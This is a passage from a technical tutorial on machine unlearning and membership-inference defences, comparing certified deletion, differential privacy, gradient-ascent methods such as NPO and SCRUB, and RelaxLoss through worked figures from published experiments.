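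Noisy fine-tuning avoids these assumptions, and the survey *SoK* (2026) describes it as the typical approach for deep networks. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) presents one version. The operator first scales the parameters down, if necessary, so that their overall length is below a fixed limit. The original model and a retrained one then start within a known distance of each other. Next, the operator trains on the retain set for a fixed number of steps, capping the length of each gradient and adding random noise to every parameter. The noise gradually blurs the difference between the two starting points. Finally, the operator fine-tunes normally on the retain set, which cannot weaken the guarantee because it does not use the forget set.

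This certificate compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy procedure, so it does not guarantee accuracy. For example, a procedure that replaced every model with random numbers would satisfy it perfectly.

Koloskova and colleagues deleted a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a network of 20,000 parameters, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Their method took 10 epochs (passes through the data) to reach 40% accuracy and 23 to reach 50%, while retraining took 18 and 30. These accuracies are low for CIFAR-10. Accuracy was much higher when they used a public pretrained network and unlearned only the last three layers, but the method then saved only about 10% of the epochs at 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and took 32 epochs instead of 34 to reach 60% on CIFAR-100.

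Dolgova and Stich attribute this to the guarantee, which covers any starting model, including one with random parameters. If the procedure misses a target accuracy 1% of the time when started from the trained model, then with ε = 1 it misses at most about 2.7% of the time when started from random parameters. The same number of steps would then train a good model from scratch, so the procedure can't be much faster than the best way of retraining.

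A run plotted by Koloskova and colleagues fits this argument. Each noisy step also halved the parameters, so after 30 steps less than a billionth of their original values remained. The model then recovered quickly, which they take as a sign that useful information had survived. It seems at least as likely that it recovered quickly because training had a better starting point.

Noise harms larger networks more, because its total length grows with the square root of the number of parameters. When Dolgova and Stich applied noisy fine-tuning to a small vision transformer (a type of image network), accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover. Their method instead adds noise to one block of parameters at a time, and replaces the worst-case distance between the two starting points with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. When they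 deleted one CIFAR-10 class, their model scored 83.4%, compared with 86.1% for retraining, and the procedure took 0.85 minutes instead of 46.

That speed depends on work done beforehand. Dolgova and Stich estimated the distance from ten pairs of training runs, with and without a deletion, which takes far more computation than one retraining. The estimate saves computation only if it is reused over many similar requests, and the operator has to repeat it if the kind of deletion changes. The certificate also depends on the estimate, because if the true distance is larger, the real ε is larger than the stated one.

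*Descend or Rewind?* (2025) proves guarantees for a different approach, in which the operator returns to an earlier training checkpoint and continues training without the forget set. This always takes less computation than full retraining, but Koloskova and colleagues note that the noise in an earlier version of the approach grows exponentially with a constant that measures how sharply the loss's gradients can change.

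### One inequality for two tasks

Differential privacy moves the protection to the original training. A training algorithm is differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set S of models,

P(model trained on the first dataset is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(model trained on the second is in S) + δ

The usual way to achieve this for networks is to cap the gradient of each example and add noise at every training step.

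The inequality limits membership inference directly. Let the two datasets be the same except that only the first contains a certain photograph, and let S be the models for which an attacker would call the photograph a member. The left side is then the attacker's true positive rate, and the probability on the right is the false positive rate:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

At ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, the attacker can identify at most about 2.7% of members. The limit rises to 20% at ε = 3, and at ε = 5 it exceeds 100% and is therefore useless. Ignoring δ, the inequality and its swapped version together cap the attacker's advantage at (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.46 for ε = 1. This cap is higher than the advantage of 0.20 that the loss threshold described earlier had against an undefended classifier, so the guarantee at ε = 1 is mainly useful for preventing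 confident identifications.

If the second dataset in the same inequality is the retain set left after deleting one photograph, the model trained with the photograph is already within ε and δ of the retrained model. Guo and colleagues point out that the operator can therefore leave the model unchanged and still satisfy the definition of certified unlearning. Bourtoule and colleagues object that the photograph still has a small influence on the model, and that ε = 0 would prevent the model from learning at all. Their objection also applies to any certificate with ε above zero.

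Certified deletion does not require private training. A classifier that stores all its examples and copies the label of the nearest one is not private, but deleting a stored example is trivial and exact. Private training also has to work for every possible dataset and request, whereas an unlearning method can use the specific retain set it is given. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) shows that unlearning can need much less noise than private training.

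### Groups and poisoned sets

The guarantee weakens quickly for groups. If training is private with ε and δ for one record, then for k records the values are kε and k × e^(kε) × δ. To cover the 500 pictures at a total ε of 1, the operator would need ε = 0.002 for each picture and at least 500 times as much noise as for one picture. In the CIFAR-100 comparison by Koloskova and colleagues, private training with this group guarantee never exceeded 20% accuracy, even when the guarantee was much weaker, at ε = 50.

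For a backdoor, let S be the models that label a certain stamped frog "ship", and suppose a clean model does so 1% of the time. With ε = 1 per picture and δ ignored, one poisoned picture can raise this to at most 2.7%, and four can raise it to at most 55%. With five or more the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee does not constrain an attacker with 500 poisoned pictures. The noise may still weaken the backdoor in practice, but the operator would have to measure that.

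### When to retrain

The table compares the computation needed for a deletion with that needed to retrain the same part of the model. The figures come from different models and datasets, so they show only rough differences.

| Method | Guarantee | Cost relative to retraining | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISA with ten shards | Exact | 10% for one picture; 99% for 50 scattered pictures | About 4 points lost on CIFAR-100 with public pretraining |
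| Stored sums, last layer only | Exact for the last layer's data | Under 2% | Depends on the fixed layers |
| Newton step with noise, last layer only | ε = 1 | Under 1% | About 5 points lost on scene photographs |
| Noisy fine-tuning, last three layers | ε = 1 | 90 to 94% | Same target accuracy as retraining |
| Differentially private training | Weakens with each extra record | None at deletion | Below 20% on CIFAR-100 with a group guarantee |

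For a deep network trained entirely on private data, retraining is the sensible choice whenever the operator needs a guarantee and has the resources to retrain. Existing certificates save little computation unless the operator relies on an estimated distance. Retraining also makes sense for a large or scattered forget set, which reaches every shard and quickly uses up a noise budget, and for deleted data that differ strongly from the rest. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) finds that unlearning such data can take longer than retraining, even for a single example.

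An operator also cannot expect certified deletion to give a more accurate model than retraining. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (Regehr, Kamath and Lowy, 2026) proves that, for a class of smooth, strongly convex losses, retraining has the best possible worst-case accuracy, up to a factor that depends on the loss, until ε is about as large as the number of parameters. For a model with 1,000 parameters, that means an ε of about 1,000, which is far too large to offer meaningful protection.

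The alternatives to full retraining are most useful to an operator who plans for deletion from the start and expects small, occasional requests. If the operator can train most of the network on public data, deleting private data from a simple last layer takes a fraction of a second. Otherwise, the operator can use SISA, which offers an exact guarantee, if the task can be learned well enough from smaller training sets.

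## Forgetting by gradient ascent on a trained model

For a deep network, certified methods save little computation over retraining. An operator who can afford neither usually tries approximate unlearning, and gradient ascent is its simplest form. Starting from the trained model, the operator raises the loss on the forget set:

new parameters = old parameters + learning rate × average gradient over a batch of the forget set

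This reverses training only roughly, because the original steps used gradients from many earlier parameter values, while ascent starts from the final ones.

The operator has to choose a learning rate and a number of steps. With the 500 pictures of the running case in batches of 64, one pass over the forget set takes eight steps, so plain ascent takes very little compute. Both settings affect how far the parameters move, but the gradient also changes during ascent. A classifier gives each class a score before it computes probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's score has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability of that class. This magnitude is 0.01 for a picture that the model classifies correctly with 99% confidence, and it rises to 0.5, fifty times as large, when the probability has fallen to 50%. An operator who sees no effect in the first few steps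 and raises the learning rate can therefore easily overshoot.

### Protecting the retain set

Raising the loss on 500 pictures also changes the model's predictions for the other 49,500. NegGrad+, a baseline that Kurmanji and colleagues recommend, adds ordinary descent on the retain set. It minimises

r × average loss on the retain set − (1 − r) × average loss on the forget set

where r is a weight between 0 and 1. Because the formula uses averages, r does not directly show how much each picture counts. With 500 pictures to forget out of 50,000, r = 0.5 gives a forgotten picture 99 times the weight of a retained one, and the two count equally only at r = 0.99.

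Kurmanji and colleagues used r = 0.95 to forget 25 pictures out of 500, which gives every picture equal weight. To forget 100 pictures out of 40,000, they used r = 0.9999, which gives a retained picture about 25 times as much weight as a forgotten one. They ran five to ten passes at a learning rate of 0.01, and warn that the loss quickly explodes when r is small. This is probably because the model already fits the retain set almost perfectly, so the descent term has almost no gradient at first and counteracts the ascent only after some damage has been done.

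SCRUB, the main method in the same paper, replaces the loss on the forget set with a distance from the original model. The operator keeps a frozen copy of the original, the teacher, and trains a second copy, the student. The distance d for a picture is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a sum over the classes of

teacher's probability × log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. The student minimises

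a × average d on the retain set + c × average loss on the retain set − average d on the forget set

where the operator sets the weights a and c. The first term keeps the student close to the teacher on retained pictures, the second keeps its answers there correct, and the third drives it away from the teacher on the forget set.

Optimising everything at once made the loss oscillate, so Kurmanji and colleagues alternate between a pass over the forget set to raise d and a pass over the retain set to lower the first two terms. They can add more retain passes at the end to repair damage. To forget 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, they used five passes over each set, with batches of 16 pictures for the forget set and 64 for the retain set.

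### The missing stopping point

Cross-entropy loss cannot fall below zero, but gradient ascent can raise it indefinitely because the negative logarithm of a probability has no upper limit. A model that gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of 2.3. The loss is 6.9 when the correct class has a probability of 0.1% and 13.8 when that probability is one in a million. If the loss for the frog in the first section should rise from 0.02 to 0.15, nothing in the update rule stops it at 0.15. SCRUB has the same problem, since the KL divergence also grows without limit as the student's probability for the teacher's preferred class approaches zero.

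In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the usual outcome of gradient ascent catastrophic collapse. They used ascent to make a Llama 2 language model forget two of 200 invented authors. The model came closest to one retrained without those two authors at the sixth step, then rapidly got worse. The best time to stop varied from task to task, with no pattern they could find.

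Kurmanji and colleagues deal with this by rewinding. They save a copy of the student after every pass, then go back to the copy whose error on the forget set is closest to the final student's error on matching held-out pictures. In one CIFAR-10 test, a simple attack that uses losses to tell forgotten pictures from unseen ones was right 65% of the time on the original model and 78% after SCRUB, so unlearning had made the deleted pictures easier to spot. Rewinding lowered the figure to 59%, compared with 54% for the retrained model. Rewinding cannot help when SCRUB stops with too low an error on the forget set, a case they also observed.

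Trippa, Campagnano and colleagues (2024), in *∇τ*, build the stopping point into the loss:

w × (average validation loss − average forget loss)² + (1 − w) × average loss on the retain set

The first term applies only while the forget loss is below the validation loss, which is the loss on held-out pictures. If these losses start at 0.02 and 0.30, the gap is 0.28. When ascent has reduced the gap to 0.07, the multiplier on the ascent gradient is a quarter of its initial size. Ascent stops when the gap reaches zero, somewhat as in loss relaxation. The weight w also falls steadily during the run.

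The average loss on the forget set can match its target even when most of the pictures have the wrong loss. If half the pictures have a loss of 0 and the other half a loss of 0.60, the average is 0.30. Each picture has its own target, which is its loss under the retrained model, and the operator does not know it. Pictures also reach their targets at different times, so a single stopping time leaves some below their targets and others above. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call this the missing targets problem in *Attribute-to-Delete*.

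### Limiting the push

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push on each example as its probability falls. Zhang and colleagues designed it for language models, where p is the probability of the answer to be forgotten and p₀ its probability under the original model. The loss for one example is

(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive setting. With β = 1 the loss starts at 1.39 and can never fall below zero, whereas the loss that ascent minimises, log p, can fall forever. The NPO gradient equals the ascent gradient multiplied by 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β). This multiplier is 1 at the start and approaches zero as the example's probability falls. If β is very small it stays close to 1, and NPO behaves like plain ascent.

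The table applies this, with β = 1, to a picture that the original model classifies with 99% confidence. It shows the pushes on the score of the correct class.

| Probability p | Cross-entropy | Push under ascent | NPO multiplier | Push under NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

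Gradient ascent makes its largest updates on examples that the model already gets badly wrong. For logistic regression with nearly unrelated forget examples, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under negative preference optimization (NPO).

NPO slows the collapse, but its loss is lowest at p = 0, which is not the right target. It still did much better than ascent in the tests with invented authors. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO gave answers that a statistical test could not distinguish from the retrained model's. At 10%, only NPO with an added retain loss did so while largely preserving the model's other abilities. Passing such a test does not show that the models are equivalent, since the test may have missed a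 difference.

Raising the retain weight from 0 to 2 improved both the forgetting and the model's general performance, perhaps because the retain loss preserved the normal form of an answer while NPO removed the facts. Raising it further to 5 weakened the forgetting.

### Testing ascent against 100 retrained models

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested ascent more strictly and reported every setting they tried rather than only the best. They trained ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 for 24 passes and chose nine forget sets. Three contained 10, 100 and 500 random pictures. The other six, of the same sizes, contained pictures at the extremes of the two main patterns in a table of estimated influences between training pictures. For plain ascent, they combined seven learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.05, with five run lengths, from one to ten passes. They tried 48 settings each for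 SCRUB and for ascent combined with descent.

For every setting they compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones, using a measure that Georgiev and colleagues had introduced, the KL divergence of margins (KLoM). A margin is a score for how strongly a model favours the correct class over the others. For one picture x,

KLoM(x) = KL divergence between the margins of the retrained models and those of the unlearned models

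A KLoM of zero means that the two sets of models treat the picture alike. If both sets of margins followed bell curves of the same width, with averages two standard deviations apart, KLoM would be 2. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues computed it separately for forget, retain and validation pictures and reported the 95th percentile in each group, so a method that succeeds only on average cannot score well. The results were unreliable with 20 or 50 models of each kind and became stable only above 80. A model that guesses at random fails this test because it is compared with working retrained models.

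Most runs either stayed close to the original model or broke it. For some of the most influential pictures, no setting of plain ascent or ascent with descent showed any sign of unlearning. On random sets, some runs of plain ascent lowered KLoM on the forget set but damaged the model. On one set of 100 pictures (0.2% of the data), some runs of ascent with descent improved the forget score without breaking the model. These runs took about 25% of the compute of a full retraining, mostly because they made six passes of descent over the retain set, compared with 24 passes in the original training.

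When the forget set had only ten random images, a few runs of plain gradient ascent seemed to succeed. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this an illusion, because finding those runs required the retrained models that unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary. Without those models, an operator would not have known which learning rate to use or when to stop.

SCRUB mostly stayed near the original model in these tests, whereas Kurmanji and colleagues reported good results. Their settings and forget sets were different, and they judged SCRUB largely by average errors, which are easier to match than the margins on individual pictures. The KL divergence is also flat where student and teacher agree, so a student that starts as an exact copy gets almost no gradient from it at first, which may explain why a short run changes so little.

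### A case where ascent goes the wrong way

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also analyse a linear classifier whose result they can calculate exactly. Suppose a group of training examples shares one feature, say a green background that always appears with the label "frog". Only these examples use the feature's weight w, and each has the loss e^(−w). The group contains 100 of the 900 retained examples and 5 of the 100 forgotten ones. Training also adds a ridge penalty, (λ/2)w² with λ = 0.1, which discourages large weights.

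At the minimum, the pull of the data towards a larger weight balances the penalty:

share of the examples in the group × e^(−w) = λw

The solution is w = W(share/λ), where W is the Lambert function and W(z) is the number w that satisfies w × e^w = z. Ascent with descent subtracts the average forget loss from the average retain loss, so "share" is a difference for this method.

| Model | Share | Share/λ | Weight w |
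|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 105/1,000 = 0.105 | 1.05 | 0.585 |
| Retrained | 100/900 = 0.111 | 1.11 | 0.606 |
| Ascent with descent | 100/900 − 5/100 = 0.061 | 0.61 | 0.407 |

Retraining raises the weight slightly, because green backgrounds are rarer in the forget set (5%) than in the retain set (11%), and deleting the forget set makes them more common in what remains. Ascent with descent lowers the weight, because raising the loss on five green-background frogs requires a smaller weight. The weight moves in the wrong direction from the first step and ends up moving about eight times as far as retraining would move it. Stopping early only limits the harm, because the original weight is closer to the retrained one than any later point on the path.

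This happens because the two sets are correlated and depend on the same weight. If the five forgotten examples had a feature that no retained example shared, the retrained weight on it would be zero, and lowering the weight would at least move it toward that value at first. The more the forgotten pictures resemble the retained ones, the more of the loss on the forgotten pictures depends on parameters that the model relies on for the retained ones.

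The result also depends on the number of forgotten examples in the group. With 100 retained examples and the other figures unchanged, ascent with descent moves the weight in the wrong direction for 2 to 11 forgotten examples. With 12, it moves the weight in the right direction but too far, to about −0.10, when the target is only 0.003 below the original weight of 0.609. With 15 or more, there is no minimum, and the weight falls without limit.

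The calculation assumes that different groups share no features, that all examples in a group agree, and that an exponential loss replaces the usual logistic one. Both averages have the same weight, so each forgotten example counts nine times as much as a retained one. A smaller weight on the forget term reduces the error. Without ascent, descent on the retain set leads to exactly 0.606, because this model has a single minimum. The penalty remains a descent term, as it usually does in practice. A second version, in which two groups partly overlap, gives the same wrong direction for a range of sizes. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves that ascent must fail in a neural network.

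Another of their small examples shows why later training on the retain set may not repair the harm. It has 14 training examples at four points on a line. Four positive examples share the last point, and the operator wants to forget two of them. Retraining without those two leaves the boundary between the classes where it was and classifies 11 of the remaining 12 examples correctly. In ascent with descent, the two forgotten examples cancel the two retained ones at the same point, so training favours a boundary that misclassifies two of the 12. That boundary is a local minimum, so further descent on the retain set can leave the model stuck there.

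### Aiming at the retrained model

Some of these problems disappear if the operator chooses the right direction. Wu and colleagues show that, close to the original model, the move to the retrained one is approximately

(size of forget set ÷ size of retain set) × gradient of the forget loss ÷ curvature of the retain loss

This formula is the Newton step from the previous section, written with averages. Plain ascent leaves out the curvature, so it moves too far in directions where the retained pictures' loss rises steeply, and not far enough in others. In the green-background example, with the ridge penalty counted in both losses, the formula gives (1/9) × 0.0306 ÷ 0.162 = 0.021. Adding this to 0.585 gives 0.606, the retrained weight. For deep networks, the formula has the same weaknesses as any Newton step.

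Georgiev and colleagues instead predict the retrained model's outputs and train towards them. They first train many models on random subsets of the data. For each picture, they then fit a linear formula that predicts the margin by adding up one coefficient for every training picture in the subset. For example, if the formula predicts a margin of 6 for a picture of a frog when the model trains on everything, and the coefficients of the forgotten pictures add up to 2, the predicted margin after retraining is 4. Finally, they fine-tune the original model on the forget set and a sample of other pictures until its outputs match the predictions.

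Each picture now has its own target, and training has a natural end. On CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, this method came close to retraining, as measured by KLoM, and did better than the ascent methods. Predicted targets worked nearly as well as outputs taken from real retrained models. The main drawback is that the method needs many preliminary models, and Mavrothalassitis and colleagues doubt that it scales once the computation for these is included. As with the distance estimates in the previous section, this computation is most worthwhile when the operator can spread it over many requests.

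How far the criticism of ascent applies also depends on the forget set, because a large rise in loss is a mistake for random pictures but the goal for mislabelled ones. Kurmanji and colleagues swapped the labels of 100 pictures from two classes and then unlearned them. Before unlearning, the network confused the two classes on 92 test pictures. SCRUB reduced this to about 20, close to the retrained model's 18, while NegGrad+ reduced it only to 69. Ascent on triggered inputs also aims for a large rise in loss.

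### Damage to similar pictures

If ascent does harm through shared features, it should do the most harm on the retained pictures that most resemble the forgotten ones. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) proves this for linear regression with a single deleted example. For a large training set, the extra error on a retained example, compared with retraining, is proportional to the square of its overlap with the deleted one (the inner product of their features). The extra error is therefore nine times as large for an overlap of 0.9 as for an overlap of 0.3.

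One experiment used gradient ascent to try to make a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100 forget half of the couch pictures in its training data. This took 1.8 seconds, compared with 26 minutes for retraining, and the overall figures looked good.

| Accuracy on | Retrained model | Gradient ascent | Local teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All retained pictures | 99.9% | 98.6% | 99.4% |
| All test pictures | 72.1% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
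| Forgotten couches | 47.4% | 68.6% | 53.4% |
| Retained couches | 99.7% | 66.6% | 97.4% |
| Test couches | 49.6% | 31.0% | 43.0% |

The damage to retained couches hardly affects overall accuracy because couches are one class in a hundred. After ascent, the model had become worse at couches in general, and recognised the forgotten and retained ones about equally well. More steps would probably bring accuracy on the forgotten couches closer to 47.4%, but would also lower it further on the retained ones, so no number of steps would fix both. The same pattern appeared for five other classes, for deletion of 90% of a class, and for a different type of network trained on house numbers.

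The last column shows Dolgova and Stich's proposed remedy. They train a small network, the local teacher, only on the retained pictures most similar to the forget set. They then train the original model to match the teacher's predictions on the forgotten pictures, while continuing ordinary training on the retain set. The whole procedure took 15% as long as retraining. Similarity was essential, because with a teacher trained on random retained pictures, accuracy on the forgotten couches fell to 20%, far below the retrained model's. Even with the better teacher, accuracy on test couches was almost seven points below the retrained model's.

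### Recognising too little and too much ascent

An operator can make most of the following checks without a retrained model. These checks are meant for a forget set of ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, because a high loss on poisoned pictures does not indicate a problem.

| Check | Too little ascent | Too much ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the forget set, compared with held-out pictures of the same kind | Clearly lower | Clearly higher |
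| Accuracy on a random forget set | Still close to training accuracy | Well below test accuracy |
| Retained pictures most similar to the forget set | Almost no change | Accuracy falls, even if the overall figure holds up |
| General behaviour | Almost the same as the original model's | Test accuracy falls; a language model repeats words or writes gibberish |

Dolgova and Stich describe a way to find the vulnerable pictures before unlearning. The operator sorts the retained pictures by similarity to the forget set, takes one ascent step on a copy of the model and checks where accuracy drops most. If a slightly different learning rate or one more pass turns an apparent success into a broken model, the success was probably luck, and the operator should set the rule for choosing settings before looking at the final score.

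An operator who can run a pilot study should also check that the data to be forgotten has a measurable effect on the model. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compared the original model with models retrained without 0.2% of the data. KLoM was 2.72 on the forget set and 2.88 on the retain set. Even before unlearning, then, the original model differed no more from the retrained models on the digits to be forgotten than on the rest, so a method that did nothing would have seemed to work.

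Average losses can hide both kinds of error, so the operator should compare the full distribution of losses on the forget set with the distribution on held-out pictures. If some forgotten pictures still have unusually low losses while the model is already losing accuracy on similar retained ones, as with the couches, changing the number of steps will not help. The operator then needs to set separate targets for the forgotten pictures or retrain the model.

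## Lowering membership inference risk: relaxed loss and targeted unlearning

A membership attacker also compares losses on training pictures with losses on unseen ones, so an operator can use gradient ascent to protect privacy even when nobody has asked for a deletion. The operator can apply it during training to keep the loss from falling too low, or after training to unlearn the records that seem most exposed.

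### Why the loss gives members away

Yeom and colleagues prove that a gap between the average loss on training examples and on new ones is enough for an attack. Suppose the loss can never exceed some number B. An attacker who sees a picture's loss can call it a member with probability 1 − loss/B. The attacker's advantage (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) is then

(average loss on non-members − average loss on members) ÷ B

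With B = 5 and averages of 0.55 and 0.05, the advantage is 0.10. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, but if the attacker counts every loss above 5 as 5, the formula holds for the capped losses.

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, derive the best possible attack under an assumption about training. They assume that the probability of ending up with a particular set of parameters is proportional to exp(−total training loss ÷ T), where the temperature T measures how random training is. Adding a picture to the training set then makes models with a low loss on that picture more likely. If the picture was equally likely to be in or out of the training set, the attacker should call it a member when

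loss < −T × log(average of exp(−loss ÷ T) over models trained without the picture)

The right-hand side is a threshold for that one picture, a kind of average of the losses it would have in models that never trained on it, with more weight on the low ones. If the loss is 0.15 in half of those models and 2.0 in the other half, the threshold for T = 1 is 0.70. The rule depends on the model only through its loss on the picture, so under this assumption an attacker who can inspect the parameters has no advantage over one who sees only the loss.

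Real training only roughly fits the assumption, but together the two results suggest defending by bringing the losses of members and non-members closer together. They also suggest that matching only the average losses may leave some pictures exposed, because the best attack compares each picture's loss with its own threshold.

### Flooding: a minimum level for the training loss

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, proposed a way to hold the loss at a chosen level. Their aim was better accuracy on new data, and privacy played no part in it. A classifier that already gets every training picture right can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, and this overconfidence can harm its performance on new pictures. Their method, flooding, replaces the loss L on each batch with

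|L − b| + b

where b is the flood level. Above the level, this equals L, and training proceeds as usual. Below it, the expression equals 2b − L, so a descent step on it is an ascent step on L. With b = 0.10 and L = 0.04, the flooded loss is 0.16, and the next step raises L. Flooding takes one extra line of code, and the developer chooses b by trying several values and comparing accuracy on held-out data.

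Applying the flood level to each batch separately has a slightly different effect from applying it to the average loss. If two batches have losses of 0.05 and 0.15, their average is exactly at the flood level of 0.10, so training on both at once would not push the parameters in either direction. Training on them separately takes an ascent step on the first and a descent step on the second. The parameters therefore keep changing while the loss stays near b. Ishida and colleagues expected them to drift into a region where small changes hardly affect the loss. In their experiments, the loss surface did become flatter, and performance on test data improved.

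### RelaxLoss step by step

Chen and colleagues use the same reversal to protect privacy. In RelaxLoss, the operator picks a target loss, and the training program does the following for every batch:

1. It computes the average cross-entropy loss and compares it with the target.
2. If the loss is at or above the target, it takes an ordinary descent step.
3. If the loss is below the target, it takes an ascent step on even-numbered passes through the data.
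4. On odd-numbered passes, it instead evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes.

The probabilities that correspond to the target losses explain the last step. A picture has a loss of 0.5 when the classifier gives its true class a probability of exp(−0.5), or 0.61. No other class can then have more than 0.39, so the classifier still gets the picture right. At a loss of 1.0, the true class has a probability of only 0.37, and a wrong class may have a higher one.

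Suppose the classifier gives a picture of a cat 0.37 for "cat" and 0.50 for "dog", and spreads the remaining 0.13 over the other eight classes. The program builds a new label that keeps 0.37 for "cat" and gives each of the nine wrong classes 0.07, then takes a descent step towards it. The gradient for each class's score is its current probability minus its new target, which is zero for "cat" and 0.43 for "dog". The step therefore mainly lowers the score for "dog", so the classifier can become correct again without becoming confident. On the CIFAR pictures, Chen and colleagues applied this step only to those the classifier got wrong.

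Flooding and RelaxLoss both set a loss level at which training switches between gradient descent and ascent, which plain gradient ascent lacks. Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defence against poisoned data, uses the same kind of threshold. However, the level applies only to the average loss over a batch, so the loss on individual images can still be far from it.

RelaxLoss also spreads out the training losses. As the previous section showed, gradient ascent pushes harder on images with a higher loss, so high losses rise faster than low ones. Chen and colleagues argue that this helps because a wider spread of member losses overlaps more with the losses of non-members. Across models trained with various defences, the variance of the training loss had a correlation of −0.85 with attack success. The defences also differed in other ways, so the correlation does not show how much of the protection came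 from the spread.

### What the first tests found

Chen and colleagues measured attacks by the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random member has a lower loss than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The table of eight pictures in the first section has four members and four non-members, which makes 16 pairs. The member has the lower loss in 10 of them, so the AUC is 0.625.

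The loss-threshold attack had an AUC of 0.84 against a small network, ResNet-20, trained on 12,000 CIFAR-10 images without a defence. Relaxed loss lowered the AUC to 0.67 with a target loss of 0.5 and to 0.57 with a target loss of 1.0.

A separate comparison used the target that gave the most protection without lowering test accuracy. The attackers had full knowledge of the defence and trained their own shadow models (models used to learn how members and non-members look) with RelaxLoss and the same settings. The table shows the best attack's accuracy when half the pictures were members.

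| Network and data | No defence | RelaxLoss, attack not adapted | RelaxLoss, adapted attack | Calling every correctly classified picture a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 50.0% | 56.0% | 57% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | 50.0% | 68.2% | 63% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 92.6% | 50.0% | 57.8% | 59% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 97.5% | 50.0% | 84.2% | 79% |

The scores of exactly 50.0% probably arise because the attacker sets the threshold on undefended models, where members tend to have losses near zero. RelaxLoss lifts nearly all losses above that threshold, so the attacker labels everything a non-member and is right half the time. Moving the threshold undoes much of the protection, especially for VGG-11.

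The last column follows from the accuracies that Chen and colleagues report for the defended models. With RelaxLoss, VGG-11 classified 99.7% of its CIFAR-100 training pictures correctly but only 41.4% of the test pictures. The crude attack from the first section, which uses only whether the answer is correct, would therefore be right about 79% of the time. Chen and colleagues left out such attacks because they considered them strictly weaker than the ones they tested, but this one does far better than the unadapted attacks. The two networks differ in how much they overfit. RelaxLoss reduced ResNet-20's gap between training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 29.5 to 13.2 percentage points, but VGG-11's gap on CIFAR-100 only from 58.6 to 58.3.

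### Attacks on the most exposed pictures

Average results can also hide a defence's failure to protect particular people. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, illustrate this with a deliberately absurd defence that publishes whether one person's record was in the training data and reveals nothing about anybody else. In a dataset of 50,000 records, this defence raises an attacker's true positive rate by at most 1 in 50,000, so it would pass an ordinary evaluation.

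Real networks also expose some training examples much more than others. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 undefended models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to estimate how often an attacker could identify each picture as a member while wrongly flagging it in only 0.1% of the models that had not trained on it. The rate was 99.9% for the most exposed picture, compared with about 4% in a standard evaluation over all the pictures. The most exposed pictures included mislabelled and unusual ones, such as a boat on land.

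Training thousands of models for every defence would take too long, so Aerni and colleagues used 500 CIFAR-10 pictures with random wrong labels as stand-ins for the worst case. They trained 64 models per defence, each on the other 49,500 pictures and a random half of the 500. Each model was the target in turn, and the attacker used the other 63 to learn how models respond to each of the 500 pictures when it is in the training set and when it is not. The attack, which is explained in the section on testing removal, therefore had a separate rule for each picture.

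For RelaxLoss, the target loss was 0.59, the highest value that kept test accuracy at 88% or more. This corresponds to a true-class probability of 0.55. The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Defence | Test accuracy | Members identified, ordinary pictures | Members identified, worst-case pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
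| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Noisy training, more noise | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Noisy training, less noise | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |

RelaxLoss protects ordinary pictures, reducing the share the attacker identified from 13.4% to 2.2%, but it does little for mislabelled ones. Suppose a picture of a truck is labelled "frog". A model that has never seen it might give "frog" a probability of 0.1%, a loss of 6.9, while a model trained on it with RelaxLoss might give it a loss of 2 (both losses are invented). A loss of 2 is well above the target of 0.59 and high for a member, so a single threshold for all pictures would miss it. But an attacker who knows that this picture normally has a loss of about 6.9 would identify it as a member. The picture-by-picture threshold of Sablayrolles and colleagues would lead one to expect this weakness.

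The accuracy figures also look worse than the original results, in which RelaxLoss did not reduce accuracy. Part of the drop from 94.5% to 88.9% may come from a difference in training, because only the undefended model's training data included shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures.

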